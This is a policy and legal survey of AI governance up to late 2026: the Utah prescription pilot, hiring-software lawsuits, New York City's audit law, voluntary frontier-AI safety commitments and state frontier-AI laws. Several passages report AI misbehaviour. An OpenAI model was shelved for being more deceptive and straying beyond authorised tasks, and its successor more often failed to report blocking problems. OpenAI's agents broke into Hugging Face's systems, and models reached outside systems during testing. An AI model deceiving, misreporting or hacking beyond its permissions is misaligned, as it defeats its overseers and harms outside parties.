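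Utah had already agreed to a similar arrangement in January 2026, letting software from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gave results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking every case. The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the software recommended. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, and overall at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. Once doctors check only about 10 per cent, most renewals like the roughly 3 per cent that neither approved would go straight to the pharmacy. The sample was small, the doctors reported the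 data themselves, and a disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the state had made it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the pilot, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The doctors with the most relevant expertise had no power to stop the pilot, and the state kept it going after replying the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

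A doctor who signs a prescription is normally liable for mistakes in it, but the courts have not yet decided whether an AI company would be, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs at companies that use software from Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold in California for themselves and other applicants. They say the company collects information about applicants from sources such as social media, scores each one from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and sells the results to employers, who often discard low scorers before a person reads their applications. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action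 Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, with the same kind of duties as the credit bureau that recorded Ruth's false debt.

The argument depends on two definitions in the Act. A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply consumer reports to others. A consumer report is a communication by such an agency that bears on somebody's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, among other things, and that a business will use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. Neither definition mentions technology. A score that predicts how well somebody will do in a job fits the definition of a consumer report fairly easily, but it is harder to establish whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

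In April 2026 Eightfold asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (summary in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In July it added that it neither compiles files from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Eightfold resembles a spreadsheet maker if it only sorts the CVs an employer has received, but it looks much more like a credit bureau if it adds facts from elsewhere or draws on what other employers' applicants submitted. The two sides disagree about which it does, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must normally assume that the complaint's factual claims are true.

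In 2024, the federal consumer finance agency published guidance that the Act could cover such scores, which supported the applicants' case. The agency withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, but the statute did not change, and private parties can sue without the agency's agreement. The case was still undecided on 1 October 2026, when Mills (2026) surveyed the field in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

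If the applicants win, employers will have to get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score, and provide a copy of the report before rejecting anyone because of it. The copy would matter because the Act's general right to see one's file does not extend to "risk scores or predictors". Applicants could then have false facts corrected, such as a job they never held. Disputing the score itself would be harder because, while Ruth's lender could confirm whether she had borrowed $4,000, no record shows whether an applicant deserves a 2 or a 4 for likelihood of success.

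Applicants would not have to prove that the software was biased. For a million applicants, the Act's fixed damages for wilful violations would total between $100 million and $1 billion.

Applicants can also sue under older discrimination laws. In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday, which sells similar screening software, must face claims under California's discrimination law and the federal ban on disability discrimination (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lin rejected Workday's argument that the California law did not apply to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere. The applicants do not need to show that anyone compiled a report, but they will have to prove discrimination using data that Workday and its customers hold.

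### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City wrote a new rule for hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

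The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it advances 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, women have an "impact ratio" of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. General promises of fairness leave the choice of measure open, but the city picked one close to demographic parity. It set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though doing so may break discrimination law.

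The law provides for a named duty-holder, a deadline, a public record, an outside reviewer and a fixed fine. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

That figure cannot show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview and work history 30 per cent each needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally does not. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell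 anyone. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 9 per cent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either a breach or an exemption.

Employers also had a reason to read the definition narrowly. An employer that considers itself exempt runs a small risk of a modest fine, but it avoids publishing a poor impact ratio that rejected applicants could use as evidence in a discrimination suit.

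The city did little to test those decisions. It relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software scored them. Complaining was also difficult: when the state's auditors called the city's helpline to try it, three-quarters of their calls were misdirected. The city had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of the 17 may have had a valid exemption that the auditors couldn't see from outside, but the law's wording alone can't explain so large a difference.

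The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Since January 2026 the city has opened investigations without waiting for complaints and has issued its first fines, according to Mills, who does not give their number or size. Unlike the students, investigators can demand to see how an employer weighs its scores. But they still have to guess which employers to ask, because the law never required companies that use scoring software to declare it and explain why they think they are exempt.

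## Voluntary AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build frontier models have had even more freedom than New York employers, who can decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring software. Until 2026, no American statute required these companies to test a model before release for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They instead made public promises to President Biden's White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, in their own documents, and in an accord with President Trump in September 2026.

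### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sort the commitments into three groups. The two safety commitments are to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous abilities, and to share what the company learns about risks. The two security commitments are to reward people who report flaws, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The other four concern public trust, and range from marking AI-generated pictures to using AI against problems such as cancer.

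Parts of the commitments describe acts that a company either performs or doesn't, such as offering a reward for reported flaws. Other parts state principles. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to do that.

It was also unclear which models the commitments covered. The July version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If Inflection had built a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, its promises would not have applied, even if the model was the strongest it had ever made. The September version closed that loophole by comparing a new model with the same company's best existing one. Neither version defined how to measure "overall more powerful". The Center for AI Safety's *AI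 Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the commitments did not cover models already on the market.

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments and hoped they would lead to binding measures.

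### Scoring 16 companies on what they published

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about trust and safety teams became four indicators: whether the company empowers those teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. They applied all 30 indicators to each of the 16 signatories, accepting only evidence that the companies themselves had published and that the researchers could gather by 31 December 2024.

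The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged a little over half.

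A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had done what it promised. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without saying so. A developer that stores its model weights on isolated machines but publishes no details, because they would help a thief, would get a zero on the indicator for securing weights. A developer that publishes a page about strict access controls would get a point even if its engineers ignored them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. The promise on weights was also a poor fit for some signatories, which largely don't develop models.

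The FTC's survey of websites in 2000 had a similar limit, since its staff mostly recorded the statements on the sites. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company with a high score might have published the same reports without making the commitments. Larger developers also had more models to report on and more staff to write about them.

The study is therefore stronger evidence about how the commitments were designed than about how companies behaved. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. More than a year after most companies had signed, a careful search could not establish whether they had kept their promises in about half of the cases. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, apply only to companies they fit, and allow public checking. For instance, six months after signing,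 a company could publish a report listing what it did under each promise and what it would have done anyway.

### Seoul and the first deadline

In May 2024 another set of 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. The group included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable". Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

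The promise to publish was much closer to an operational rule than anything agreed in 2023, because it gave each company one document to produce by a set date. In December 2025 METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. So ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework that METR recognised, and they faced no penalty. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would revise it within three months, but the revision took six.

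The promise not to develop a dangerous model is more important and much harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Companies are asked to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in that judgement, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a report on its safety testing only weeks later. The company said that it was honouring the commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

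Chinese developers made similar promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

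### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, says how it will test for it, and promises what it will do if a model has it. Anthropic published the first well-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger protection against theft and misuse for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could give that much help, so it applied the stronger protections before release.

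That is decent evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. The condition was written down in advance, which made it harder for hurried managers to argue that the model was probably fine. But Anthropic had written the condition, run the tests and interpreted the results, and it could rewrite the framework at any time.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anyone relying on OpenAI's commitments would therefore also have to consider whether any of its rivals might release such a system.

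### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also adds regular public risk reports, some with outside review. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

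Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies may end up setting the pace, and the developer that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The company added that it could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from governments, and that tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

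Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive. A haulage firm that takes its lorries off the road whenever a brake check is overdue will lose contracts to firms that don't, and the roads may be no safer. A law that requires every haulier to do brake checks avoids this problem. But if Anthropic is right, the same reasoning applies to any costly promise a company makes alone, including the ones it has kept.

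Critics object that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change showed how poorly prepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

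Anthropic could withdraw the old promise without anyone else's agreement, whereas a university needs its review board's vote to drop a condition the board has imposed on a study. Nobody can say whether Anthropic's promise would ever have stopped a training run.

### OpenAI shelves a model

By contrast, Reuters reported seven months later, on 28 September 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters cited The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

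This is the best available example of a company keeping to its own standard when doing so required a sacrifice. No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop, and it gave up a release scheduled for the following month. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention a problem that had blocked its work.

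One decision cannot show how often companies follow such standards, because outsiders rarely learn about models that narrowly passed or tests that managers waived. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a much less flattering report from the same week, a New York Times article of 29 September which said that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

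The timing also makes it hard to credit the internal standard alone. OpenAI was facing lawsuits, bad publicity over the break-in and a meeting at the White House the next day. A company under that much pressure has reasons to hold back a deceptive model whatever its framework requires, and those reasons may weaken when the pressure eases.

### The Accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch at the White House. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. All of the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon, which had also signed in 2023, attended but did not sign the accord.

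The two-page document has four parts, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company should:

1. "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
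3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the work and receiving the reports.

The clause on hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

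The third part calls for a reviewer from outside the company, which looks like the biggest advance on the 2023 commitments. But the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer's only control is a weekly check of 100 conversations for signs of hacking. An auditor who confirms that staff do this every week can give the developer a clean report, even if 100 is far too few. The AI companies will also hire their own auditors, as Facebook did with PwC, which passed Facebook's privacy controls despite the Cambridge Analytica leak.

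The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the companies, the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company says so |
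| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | Only if the company says so |

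The dates make the Accord much more exact, but they mostly fix when a company must set something up, and none fixes when an auditor must finish. For the last item, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Under that wording, a company whose committee first meets in June could still have kept its commitment to aim for January.

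The three sets of commitments compare as follows on the seven features of an enforceable duty:

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026, with its dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Clear trigger | A "more powerful" model, with no test of power | A date for the framework, then thresholds each company sets | Dates for setting up controls and hiring an auditor |
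| Conduct an outsider can check | A few acts, such as offering rewards for reported flaws | Whether a framework exists | Whether a plan for controls appears |
| Record left behind | Public reports on some models | The framework | The plan, and reports to the company's board |
| Independent reviewer | Outside testers the company picks | Optional | An auditor the company hires |
| Enforcer with power to act | None | None | None |
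| Consequence fixed in advance | None | None | None |

The commitments have become more precise and now have a reviewer, but the last two rows of the table have stayed empty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the administration announced no way to enforce it. On the day of the signing, Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force he created a few days later has negotiated dates, but the pledges remain voluntary.

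A separate arrangement from August 2026 comes closer to approval in advance. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that developers can let the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The FDA has the same 30 days to object to a drug trial, but the AI review is optional, and the administration does not plan to publish its terms. Sources told Nolan that the text does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that it appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who has long opposed heavy regulation, feared the opposite problem, a "de facto licensing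 regime" run in secret. Without the published terms, outsiders cannot judge which concern is better founded.

Companies have also continued to sign statements of principle. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

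### Can consumer law enforce a safety claim?

The law against deception made some privacy promises legally binding, and it might do the same for safety promises. Eight state attorneys general tried a similar approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

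Consumer law fits these suits fairly well, because OpenAI made its claims to the people who used the product, and the states can point to users who came to harm. Most states' consumer laws also allow a fine for a first violation, whereas the FTC usually has to wait until a company breaks an order before it can seek one. The word "safe" is harder to challenge, because courts tend to treat vague praise of a product as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. A state has a better case against a specific statement, such as a claim that a filter blocks certain conversations with children. If the states win on specific statements, companies will have a reason to make fewer of them, as websites did with privacy.

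A promise to hire an auditor is a harder case. If a signatory of the Accord falsely announced in January that it had hired one, the FTC would presume that the claim mattered to customers, as it does with express claims. But the company could reply that it made the promise to the White House, and that hardly anyone picks a chatbot because of its auditor. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. A company that missed the deadline and said so would not have deceived anyone, unless the states could show that it never meant to keep the promise.

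Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

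California's law avoids the main weakness of deception law because it also bans unfair practices, so the non-profits don't need to find a broken promise. They still face at least two obstacles. A private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to fight the practice, but the companies will probably dispute whether these groups did. The judge would then have to decide how much risk to humanity is unfair, with no statute or earlier case that sets a level, and might well conclude that the question belongs to the legislature. If executives' warnings become evidence against their companies, the suit would also give other executives a reason not to voice their concerns.

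None of these cases had produced a ruling on the companies' safety claims by early December 2026. Even a victory would come too late to protect a user who had already followed dangerous medical advice, and a fine paid years later would not undo the kind of catastrophe that the safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the most obvious advantage. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before the companies signed it. The Accord's first deadlines fell three months after the signing. Congress has moved much more slowly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI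 task force.

Voluntary measures are also flexible. Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues accept that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same aim, and let each company use one approach across countries with very different laws. They can also let a company focus on safety instead of on minimising its legal risk. A statute written in 2023 might have required tests that were useless by 2026. In Kaplow's terms, it would have been a rule that needed constant rewriting.

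Developers also know more than anyone else about their own models, which is one assumption behind Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles. Anthropic could write a policy about biological weapons in 2023 because its staff had been testing whether models could help make them. Few regulators could have written one. This advantage is shrinking because government institutes in Britain and elsewhere now test frontier models themselves.

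The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that they can give legislators a basis for law. Companies tried out safety frameworks for two years before any American state required them, and Zhang and colleagues show that California and New York then passed laws obliging large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Legislators could see which parts companies had managed to carry out, so they did not have to start from nothing. The Accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, while noting that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

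An industry that drafts its own commitments will probably leave out what it finds inconvenient. Zuckerberg, who proposed the Accord, reportedly also drafted it, and it has no penalty, no published audit and no outsider who can stop a release. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine days before the signing, 73 per cent of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

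The web privacy promises of the 1990s give some support to both sides. They spread quickly and the FTC could enforce them, but Congress never passed the general privacy law that the FTC asked for in 2000. AI frameworks have already done better at leading to legislation, since two large states turned them into legal duties within about two years of the first examples. But companies can abandon voluntary measures as quickly as they adopt them, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make its promise to pause in 2023 or to drop it in 2026.

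## Laws on the most advanced AI models, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI developers publish the kind of safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. The European Union has gone further and can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover or order a model off the market. California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, but the governor vetoed it.

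### The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for later breaches, if a breach caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety.

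Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and said it could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

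Exactly a year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was probably not the decisive objection to SB 1047. The new bill imposed lighter duties. It had no ban on dangerous releases, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that bills of its generation dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. In the intervening year, experts working at Newsom's request had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which favoured making companies disclose more and giving others the means to check those disclosures.

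### Two sizes of developer under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to perform that many. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

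| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model, including its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
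| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models in use inside the company | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Pay a fine under the Act for a breach | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows a gap in enforcement. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must report an incident, but the section on fines applies only to large developers. If the start-up failed to report, the attorney general would need another law to punish it.

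Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold for casualties at 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

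### A company's own framework becomes binding

A large developer's framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company must review the framework every year. The attorney general can sue if the company violates it.

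SB 53 closes two loopholes that weakened privacy promises on the web. A website could avoid a deception charge by promising nothing, but a large AI developer has to write something under all ten headings. Deception law also covers only claims that matter to customers. SB 53 forbids materially false statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

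A third route is for the company to promise little. Legislative staff pointed out that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose one developer promises to halt training if a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises to "convene a review". Both can comply with the bill, but only the first could be sued for continuing to train such a model.

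SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 by explaining why. The law would have prohibited Anthropic only from ignoring the promise while keeping it on its website.

The developer must publish each new model's transparency report no later than the day of release. Nobody has to approve the report or even read it first, so no official can hold up a release the way the FDA can hold up a drug trial. The duty to publish starts only when the company makes the model available to outsiders for ordinary use. While staff are testing a model internally, the state learns about it mainly from the quarterly summaries, which are confidential.

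### Incident reports, whistleblowers and the missing auditor

A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary for the governor and legislature.

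Employees may be the state's best source of information about a developer that does not report. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on its investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team with similar concerns must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

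Wiener had also wanted an independent check, and a summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. It also dropped an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final Act, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

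Without an auditor, the attorney general has to find breaches through published documents, complaints or an investigation. The $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size, at 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". The Act does not say how to count violations. In Illinois, the counting method changed the liability for one worker's fingerprint scans from $1,000 to $1 million.

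### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was tougher than California's SB 53. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain serious risks, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But New York's governor can ask for amendments as a condition of signing a bill, as MultiState explained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

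Illinois restored mandatory audits with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Act goes "a significant step further" than the other two laws because large developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The three laws are otherwise very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

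An auditor under the Illinois law can find out whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which is hard for outsiders to tell from public documents. But as under the Accord, the company hires the auditor, who checks only whether it follows its own framework. Neither the audits nor the duty to have a framework begins until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

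Thousands of workers in Illinois have sued over fingerprint scanners, but the state's new Act does not give the public a similar right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, Latham & Watkins noted.

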